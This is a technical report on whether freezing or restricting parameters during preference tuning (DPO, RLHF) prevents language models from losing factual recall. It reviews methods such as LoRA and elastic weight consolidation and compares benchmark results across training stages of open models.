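# Can freezing or restricting parameters stop preference tuning from eroding a language model's factual knowledge?

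## The question and the methods in brief

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, and most of the facts it can state come from that stage. They then train it on far less data to answer in ways people prefer. Preference tuning is a form of this later training that uses judgements about which of several answers is better. It makes a model more useful, but it can also lower the model's scores on factual questions it used to get right. One proposed solution is to leave some of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) unchanged during preference tuning, or to limit how far they can move. The question in this report is whether that prevents the loss of factual knowledge.

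A language model might correctly answer "Italy" when a user asks "Which country is Milan in?". Its developers then train it on pairs of chat answers, one preferred and one rejected, about recipes, emails and code. No pair mentions Milan. Afterwards the model gives better chat answers and most of its factual answers are unchanged, but a few are different, and it now places Milan in Greece. The Milan error comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), in which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained models on invented place names such as "Bergadena", each assigned to a real country, and found new errors about real cities. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example prompts with the desired answers, rather than preference tuning, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about cases like this one. Much of the cleanest evidence on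 forgetting has the same limitation.

Factual recall here means a model's ability to answer factual questions from its parameters alone, with no document supplied. Preference tuning itself can lower this ability, as *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured on three sets of factual questions. A lower score doesn't show whether training has erased the facts or only hidden them.

### The stages of training

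Pretraining teaches a language model only to predict the next token in ordinary text. To predict web pages well, the model has to learn facts such as that Milan is in Italy, because knowing them makes many pages easier to predict. Pretraining doesn't specifically train the model to answer questions helpfully.

SFT keeps the same kind of objective and changes the data. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training adjusts the parameters to maximise

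$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer so far. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. Full fine-tuning is the version in which training updates every one of them.

Preference tuning comes next, and here the target is no longer a single correct text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, had people rank the model's outputs on another 33,000, and trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Then they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the score that the reward model gave. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective is

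$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (the "policy"), $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which the stage began. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

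Recent pipelines have more stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" on 100 billion more from a selected mix. Its reasoning version then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, preference tuning on about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, so it is not preference tuning in the sense used here, and it has no KL term. The order of stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in Apertus 1.5, another open model, reinforcement learning comes before the stage on preference pairs. Comparing a pretrained model with the finished chat model therefore mixes the effects of several stages, and measuring how much knowledge is lost in preference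 tuning requires checkpoints saved between stages.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal as RLHF without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the RLHF objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy under that objective has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

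$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, which is a sum over all possible answers. But the standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

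$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the new model's probability for an answer $y$ divided by the reference model's. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preferences, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. As in RLHF, $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the reference model.

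The reference model supplies the denominators of $\rho(y_w)$ and $\rho(y_l)$. At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls only to about 0.63, so moving the probabilities further can still lower it substantially. With a larger $\beta$ the same change would lower the loss more.

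The loss depends only on the difference between the ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The loss also compares the new model with the reference model only on the answers in the preference data. If no pair concerns Italian cities, no term in the loss measures a change in the probability of "Italy" as the answer to the Milan question.

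### What the layers do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position, and each block in turn updates all of these vectors. A block has two main parts.

The attention layer moves information between positions using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the value and output matrices determine what it receives. When asked "Which country is Milan in?", the model writes its answer at the end of the question, and information about "Milan" can get there only through attention. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, with two matrices in the original design and three in Meta's Llama models. It can add information associated with Milan, such as its country, to the vector for "Milan".

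Freezing one kind of layer may protect a large share of a model's stored facts, but it is unlikely to protect all of them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) traces the early collapse of pretrained facts during fine-tuning to the feed-forward layers of the small model it studies, which gives some support for freezing those layers and tuning the attention layers. But earlier work that Kaplan and colleagues review found that attention matrices store and express facts too.

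### Five ways to hold a model in place

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameter values at the start of preference tuning and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ the loss being minimised, for example the DPO loss. Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model, so $\theta_0$ already includes any damage from SFT. A restriction defined relative to $\theta_0$ can therefore protect only the knowledge that remains after SFT.

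Freezing is the simplest restriction. Write $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes, and let $M$ be a mask with a 1 for each parameter that may change and a 0 for each that may not:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + M\,\Delta\theta.$$

A mask of all ones gives full fine-tuning, and a mask of all zeros leaves the model unchanged. Methods differ in which entries they set to zero. Some freeze whole types of layer, and others freeze the lower blocks. Half fine-tuning, from Hui and colleagues, freezes a random half. It picks two of the four attention matrices in each block, then two of the three feed-forward matrices in half the blocks and one in the others. This is exactly 50% of the weights in those layers.

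Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrix frozen and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, a rank of 2 means about 49,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed the method to save memory and storage, not to preserve facts. In their experiments, they adapted only the attention matrices and froze the feed-forward layers.

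LoRA keeps $W_0$ frozen, but the model computes with $W_0 + BA$, and the product $BA$ can alter every entry of the matrix. LoRA limits the variety of changes available but not their size. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* that nothing in standard LoRA stops the update from interfering with what $W_0$ stores.

A weight penalty lets every parameter move but charges for the distance. The plain version is the L2 penalty towards the old weights:

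$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The index $i$ runs over the parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for changing them. Freezing is the extreme case, with an infinite penalty on some parameters and none on the rest. A uniform penalty is a problem because the old abilities depend more on some parameters than on others.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an answer to that trouble. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gave each parameter its own price:

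$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value, with stiffer springs for parameters that matter more. The stiffness $F_i$ is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one runs the model on examples of the old task and averages the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to parameter $i$. A large value means that a small change in that parameter would noticeably alter the old task's outputs. A parameter with 100 times the importance of another can move only a tenth as far for the same penalty. They tested the idea on small networks that learned several versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the networks forgot the first version. A uniform L2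 penalty preserved most of their performance on it but prevented them from learning the second, because it protected every weight equally. With EWC, they learned the second version and retained the first.

Estimating the importances requires examples of the old task. For language models, the old task is pretraining, and outsiders rarely have the data. Kaplan and colleagues instead used a sample of facts that the model already knew. Sliwa and colleagues used substitute datasets and applied an EWC-like penalty to the LoRA matrices alone. The families of methods are easy to combine.

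The last method puts no limit on the parameters. An output constraint charges for changes in the model's predicted probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If the old model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1 (treated as a single alternative), and the new one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. It is zero if the probabilities match, however much the weights have changed. When the reference is a frozen earlier copy of the same model, the method is also called self-distillation. The order of the two models inside the KL matters somewhat. With the old model first, as here, the penalty is large when the new model gives a low probability to an answer that used to be likely. RLHF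 puts the new model first, so the penalty is large when the new model gives a high probability to an answer that used to be unlikely.

RLHF in its usual form already constrains the model's outputs, and DPO does so implicitly. For these methods, the practical question is whether freezing parameters or using LoRA preserves anything that this constraint does not.

### Facts kept and preference learned

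Forgetting here means the drop in a model's performance on something it learned earlier, measured from before the later training to after it. For facts, the best measure uses held-out known facts, which the model could state before the later training and which the training data leave out. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, asked the model each question 20 times, preceded by different sample questions, and counted a fact as known only if the model was consistently right.

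The measured drop in accuracy depends on the baseline. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. With full fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out known facts ended 2.6 percentage points below that run's starting value, but 7.4 points below the highest value that any of their runs reached. The figures differ because accuracy can rise early in fine-tuning, probably as the model adapts to the form of the questions, before it falls.

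The related term "alignment tax" covers more than lost factual knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues used it for lower scores on reading comprehension, translation and common-sense completion after RLHF. A reading comprehension test supplies the passage that contains the answer, so a lower score on one is weak evidence that the model has lost facts such as where Milan is.

A remedy should be judged on both how many facts the model keeps and how much of the preference it learns, since a model with every parameter frozen forgets nothing but also learns nothing. Preference learning can be measured by a reward model's score or by the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the tuned model's answer. In the Alpaca experiment, which again is SFT, training only the attention layers left factual accuracy at 86.0%, against 79.5% for full fine-tuning. But a judge model preferred the attention-only model's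 answers 47.2% of the time and the fully tuned model's 50.5%, from a starting point of 38.8%, so restricting training lost a bit more than a quarter of the improvement in the answers.

Judging a method also requires comparing it with the alternatives at the same level of preference learned. Each method has a setting that can be varied, such as the share of parameters frozen, the rank $r$, or the penalty strength $\lambda$. Varying it traces out a curve of facts kept against preference learned, and a single point on one curve is little help in comparing it with another. Full fine-tuning has such a curve too, since training can be stopped earlier. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, observed reading comprehension and translation decline as the reward rose during training, and they include early stopping among the remedies they compare. Early stopping is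 the easiest alternative to freezing, so a restricted model has shown an advantage only if it keeps more facts than full fine-tuning stopped at the same level of preference learned.

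## How far factual scores fall after preference tuning

The half fine-tuning study by Hui and colleagues contains the most direct measurement of the loss, because they needed fully tuned models to compare with their half-frozen ones. They started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They ran SFT for two passes over Tülu V2, a mixture of public instruction datasets, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, updating every parameter in both stages.

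The evaluation tested factual recall with three sets of questions. NaturalQuestions consists of queries that people typed into a search engine, TriviaQA of quiz questions, and HotpotQA of questions that require combining facts. The prompts contained no worked examples. The score is exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model's output exactly matches a reference answer. The evaluation also included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

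| Model and stage | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average of the three | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 12.9 | 40.2 | 15.6 | 22.9 | 41.6 |
| 7B, after SFT | 3.2 | 26.4 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 48.5 |
| 7B, after DPO | 1.4 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 48.9 |
| 13B, pretrained | 9.6 | 24.0 | 13.4 | 15.7 | 52.2 |
| 13B, after SFT | 0.7 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 50.6 |
| 13B, after DPO | 0.1 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 52.0 |

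Most of the fall in factual scores came during SFT. SFT lowered the 7B model's scores by 8.2 points on average, and DPO lowered them by another 4.0. The corresponding drops for the 13B model were 10.8 and 2.6. DPO, the preference-tuning step, therefore accounts for about a third of the total fall in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one. Freezing parameters during preference tuning could have prevented only that part of the loss.

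DPO still removed a large share of the remaining score, 27% for the 7B model and more than half for the 13B, though the 13B model had few matching answers left to lose. The models did learn some of the preference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, the win rate rose from 7.0% to 10.7% for the 7B model and from 8.3% to 11.6% for the 13B.

Halving the learning rate didn't prevent the SFT loss. In Hui and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model's factual average after SFT was 13.7, a point lower than before.

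### Exact match and the form of the answer

The larger pretrained model scores below the smaller one on all three sets of factual questions, by 16 points on TriviaQA. But both models belong to the same family, and the larger one scores more than 10 points higher on MMLU, so it is unlikely to have learned less trivia. More likely, it often gives the correct answer in a form that exact match rejects.

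If the question is "Which country is Milan in?" and the reference answer is "Italy", exact-match scoring counts "Italy" as correct but "Milan is in Italy" and "Italy, in the region of Lombardy" as wrong. Scoring programs usually ignore capitals and punctuation, and some question sets list alternative names for an answer, but a full sentence still won't match. SFT and preference tuning on chat data both tend to teach a model to reply in full sentences.

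A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answer the model knows, and $m$ the share of those on which it writes the answer in a matching form. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the score is

$$\text{exact match} = k \times m.$$

A hypothetical model with $k = 0.45$ and $m = 0.9$ scores 40.5%. If tuning lowers $m$ to 0.6 and leaves $k$ unchanged, the score drops to 27% even though the model has lost no facts. That drop is close to the 7B model's fall on TriviaQA after SFT, from 40.2 to 26.4. But lowering $k$ to 0.3 and leaving $m$ at 0.9 also gives 27%, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the two fell.

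The comparison with the pretrained models has another weakness. Hui and colleagues gave the pretrained models the factual questions as plain text but gave them to the tuned models in a chat format that marks the user's and the model's turns. The pretrained row and the SFT row therefore differ in prompt format as well as parameters.

The strongest sign of a format effect is the result for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B. It scores 3.3 on TriviaQA and 7.2 on NaturalQuestions, where the pretrained model scored 40.2 and 12.9. The score fell by more than nine-tenths on TriviaQA, the easier set, but by less than half on NaturalQuestions, which would be a strange pattern if the drops came from lost knowledge.

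Hui and colleagues then trained the chat model, again with every parameter trainable, on a sequence of eight unrelated tasks that included summarising meetings and completing Python code. Its TriviaQA score rose to 23.9. The 13B chat model scored 44.3 after the same sequence, compared with 24.0 for the pretrained 13B model. Since these tasks can't have taught the models thousands of quiz answers, they probably changed how the models phrased their answers. Several of the tasks call for a short label or a number.

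The metric can therefore overstate the loss if tuning makes correct answers wordier, or understate it if the pretrained model's score is too low, as the 13B model's seems to be.

The step from SFT to DPO is a fairer comparison because both models answered in the chat format, but preference tuning can still distort it by making answers longer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Olmo 3* that the preferred answer in the preference pairs for their own open models was often much longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, it was longer by at least 538 tokens. Models trained on such pairs learn to write more, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length in part of their data. If UltraFeedback has a similar bias, the 7B model may have lost some of the 4.0 points after DPO because correct answers were marked wrong for containing extra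 words.

MMLU avoids most of this problem, because the model only has to choose among listed options. The 7B model's MMLU score rose after SFT and stayed up after DPO. The 13B model's score fell by 1.6 points and then recovered most of the loss. This is evidence against a general collapse of knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a loss of recall. Recognising "Italy" among four countries is easier than producing it, and random guessing gives 25%. Many MMLU questions also require reasoning, which tuning may improve, so a higher score can hide a loss of facts.

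### Newer models, stage by stage

Reports on open models now often give scores for each stage of later training. The most useful test in them is PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and applied SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For their largest model, they put three worked examples in each PopQA prompt to show the form of answer expected. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an earlier generation of Olmo, describes a PopQA test with 15 examples, scored by exact match. Ettinger and colleagues gave no examples when they tested Olmo 3, which they trained in two versions: "Think" models that write out their reasoning before answering and "Instruct" models that answer directly.

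| Model | PopQA after SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning | MMLU after SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 |

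None of these models repeats the fall that Hui and colleagues measured after DPO. In Tülu 3 405B, recall holds steady through both later stages. In all four Olmo models it rises by about 4 to 5 points with DPO and then falls by between 1 and 7 points with reinforcement learning. Noise in the test can't explain changes of this size. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations on 14 models, the standard deviation for PopQA averaged less than 0.2 points. (That figure covers repeated testing of one model. It doesn't cover the variation between training runs.)

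The rise after DPO may again come partly from the scoring, since the models probably didn't learn thousands of obscure facts from preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues list accuracy as the PopQA metric and "EM Recall" as the answer-extraction method, which suggests that a response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Under that rule, "Milan is in Italy" is correct, and a longer answer has more chances to include the right name. The same change in style could then lower a model's score in one study and raise it in the other. Neither study tested this explanation.

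The fall after reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Most of that stage rewards checkable answers, which isn't preference tuning, but it also includes general chat judged by another model, which is close to RLHF. More reinforcement learning seems to lower recall slightly further. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the run for the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, its PopQA score fell from 31.9 to 30.9 while its MMLU score rose by a point. The 7B Instruct model also finished below its SFT score on PopQA, by 2.4 points, and above it on MMLU, by 2.0 points.

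The Olmo 3 results also include SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions, but those scores come from models with access to web search. The 7B Instruct model scores about 79% with search and 3.3% without it. Ettinger and colleagues report the score without search only for the finished model, so it can't be compared across training stages.

In reports that give only MMLU, preference tuning mostly does little harm to the score. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) started from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after SFT, which scored 40.6. After DPO on five existing datasets, the scores ranged from 40.2 to 41.8, with 41.2 for UltraFeedback, which Hui and colleagues also used. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) provides a small counterexample. Its MMLU score fell from 60.6 after SFT to 58.4 after DPO, while scores on two of the three other tests in the same comparison rose.

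The loss from SFT is less well documented in the newer models, because neither the Tülu 3 nor the Olmo 3 comparison includes the pretrained model. *EngGPT2* (2026) includes a checkpoint from before SFT. Its model's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, rose from 66.8 to 73.2 after SFT and to 75.5 after preference optimisation. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 50.4 to 50.7 and then to 57.3. Preference optimisation also raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 53 to 70, so better reasoning may account for much of the gain.

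Training for the Olmo 3 Instruct models starts from the Think models after SFT, then uses a second round of SFT to teach them to answer without written reasoning. During this second round, PopQA scores fell from 20.8 to 16.5 for the 7B model and from 33.1 to 23.7 for the 32B, while MMLU scores fell by 6 to 8 points. The loss of written reasoning could explain both declines, so they are weak evidence that SFT caused forgetting.

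Another Olmo 3 experiment compares SFT and DPO on the same answers. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of the 7B Think model that scored 76.1 on MMLU. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger model, lowered the score to 72.6. When they instead used DPO to train the model to prefer those answers over a much weaker model's, it scored 75.5. MMLU is only a rough measure of recall, but the result fits the pattern in Llama 2, where SFT lowered scores more than DPO did.

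Hui and colleagues also tracked two newer models during full SFT on 143,000 instruction examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.7 on TriviaQA after the first fifth of training and 52.7 at the end. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 54.5 to 55.0 over the same period, but its NaturalQuestions score fell from 27.2 to 24.2. Any loss on TriviaQA happened before the first measurement, at step 448, so its size is unknown.

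These favourable results may not carry over to developers who never check factual recall. Lambert and colleagues used PopQA and MMLU, among other tests, to guide the development of Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and chose which model to keep partly by benchmark scores. The training recipe also seems to matter, at least in small models. Tülu 3 8B scores 29.1 on PopQA and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 20.2, although both started from the same pretrained model and both were tested with 15 worked examples in the prompt. At 70 billion parameters, the scores are 46.5 and 46.4.

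### From a lower score to a cause

Before-and-after scores describe the model that people will use, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. The scoring should still accept correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Exact match can mark "Milan is in Italy" wrong when the reference answer is "Italy", even though the user has received the right answer.

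It is much harder to tell from the scores why a model got worse. Each stage changes the data, the training objective and often the style of answer at once. A lower score after DPO could mean that training overwrote stored facts, that the model still has the facts but no longer produces them, that its answers became wordier, or that the preference data rewarded false answers. Freezing parameters is a natural remedy for overwritten facts, but it would do little about wordy answers unless it also stopped the model from learning the new style.

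A training stage's effect also depends on the training before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which studies values rather than facts, compares five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. Comparing paths can separate the last stage's effect from what the model inherited, which a single path can't do. Some of the models needed for a similar study of factual knowledge already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how varied the answers were from six Olmo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

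A factual version would also need the same prompts at every stage, a grader that accepts a correct answer in any wording, and a set of held-out known facts. Even then, a lower score would not show whether the facts were gone from the parameters.

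## Whether the missing facts are erased or hidden

A model that used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece may have lost the fact, or may still store it but fail to produce it. If tuning overwrote the weights that held the fact, freezing those weights would have saved it, and now only teaching the fact again will bring it back. If the fact is hidden, the weights that hold it still work and the damage is elsewhere, perhaps in another layer. Freezing those weights then helps only if it also prevents the change that hides the fact. Hidden facts are also easier to recover, because a different prompt or a little further training might bring them back after tuning.

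A recovery test can distinguish erased facts from hidden ones. The experimenter takes the model after the later training, trains it briefly on material that doesn't contain the missing facts, and asks about them again. If the correct answers return, the parameters must still have held the facts. If they don't, the facts may be gone, or the recovery training may have failed to recover them.

### Recovering facts about invented people

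Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran this test on invented people so that they knew exactly which facts the model had learned. Each person had a name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and the employer's city. A small transformer trained from scratch learned facts about 100,000 of these people from short biographies. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer questions about the same people, without adding new facts. A second round used questions about 20,000 new people, so the model had to learn 120,000 new answers. Both rounds were SFT with every parameter trainable.

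Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps. By then the model had seen only about 7,200 of the new questions, once each. So little training seems unlikely to overwrite hundreds of thousands of facts, and the recovery test showed that it hadn't. Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the second round, trained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half, which shared no facts with the first. Accuracy on the tested half returned to nearly 100% for the early checkpoints and to 96% for the final one. Guessing can't explain this, since the list of degree subjects alone has 100 entries. Learning 120,000 new answers therefore erased at most about 4% of the old ones.

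The collapse also occurred when the new questions had a different format from the old ones. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth delayed it from about step 200 to about step 1,000 but didn't prevent it. The amount of new material mattered more. The model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, but forgetting became pronounced as the number grew.

Recovery may be easier in this experiment than in practice for two reasons. The model had learned the old facts almost perfectly, whereas a real model has learned many obscure facts less well. The recovery training also used a large set of data, half of the old questions, covering tens of thousands of people.

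Zheng and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. After the second task, the model scored 71% at judging whether financial statements were hawkish or dovish. Its score was zero after training on school science questions, the fifth task, and 62% after training on arithmetic, the sixth. Arithmetic problems can't have taught the model about monetary policy, so it must have kept the skill while scoring zero. However, the test measured a skill rather than recall of facts, and the model may have scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format.

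### What freezing the lower layers saved

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to lost "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. To find where this happens, they compared the directions of weight changes at different stages. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the first round of question training, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the lower layers in very different directions. They therefore froze the lower layers, including the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model), and compared the result with other remedies.

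| Training on the new people | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replaying examples the model generated itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, with early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
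| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Every method in the table learned the new answers almost perfectly, so they can be compared on how well they kept the old ones. Freezing did much better than full fine-tuning, and early stopping alone couldn't have closed the gap, because accuracy on the old questions collapsed long before the model had learned the facts about the new people. But freezing prevented only about 33 points of a nearly 90-point loss, while replaying a fifth of the old questions prevented about 66. Full fine-tuning had left 96% of the old answers recoverable, so most of what the frozen model still got wrong was probably also hidden, by changes in the upper layers alone.

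The poor result for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) fits the same explanation. Zheng and colleagues found only a weak relation between EWC's importance scores and the places where the early and late updates differed most, so EWC failed to single out the lower layers. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered accuracy to 9.3% on the old questions and 94.4% on the new ones.

The theory that Zheng and colleagues offer for freezing is weaker than their experiment. They model the network as a stack of $L$ linear layers and show that the change in its final output is at most

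$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to each layer's weights, $\delta$ limits the size of those weights, and $X^0$ is the input. Freezing some layers leaves fewer that can contribute, so the limit falls. But a lower ceiling on the change doesn't prove a smaller change, and under the same assumptions freezing the top layers would lower the ceiling just as much. The case for the lower layers rests on the measured directions of the updates.

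Freezing helped less reliably outside the invented biographies. On the eight-task sequence, freezing the lowest three layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct raised the average final score from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model had to learn ten batches of changed facts, its success rate was 62.5% without freezing, 51.5% with six layers frozen from the start, and 70.9% with one layer frozen after the first batch. Too much freezing seems to hurt when the new training has to store facts. Preference tuning isn't meant to store facts, so it may tolerate more freezing, but none of these experiments included preference tuning.

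### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

The recovery tests show that facts can survive a collapse, but they don't show what hides them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves and drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half, without showing it any of the old facts again.

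Recall of group A's facts collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly eroded. Recall of group B's facts fell little during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot slowly and steadily, without a collapse. The partial recovery is a test of whether group A's facts were erased or hidden, because the training data could not have retaught them to the model.

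To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues use a much simpler network that stores each fact as a link between a key and an answer. The key $k_i$ is a vector that stands for the question, such as a name plus "birthplace". Questions resemble one another, so the keys share a component:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is particular to fact $i$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how alike the keys are. A weight matrix turns each key into a hidden state, $h_i = W k_i$, the internal vector from which the network reads its answer. When training corrects a new fact $b$ with error $\delta_b$, it changes $W$ in proportion to $-\delta_b k_b^\top$. That moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$ by $-(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b$. The particular parts of two keys barely overlap, so $k_b^\top k_a$ is close to $\alpha$. Averaged over all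 the new facts, the old hidden state moves at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the mean error on the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old hidden states shift together.

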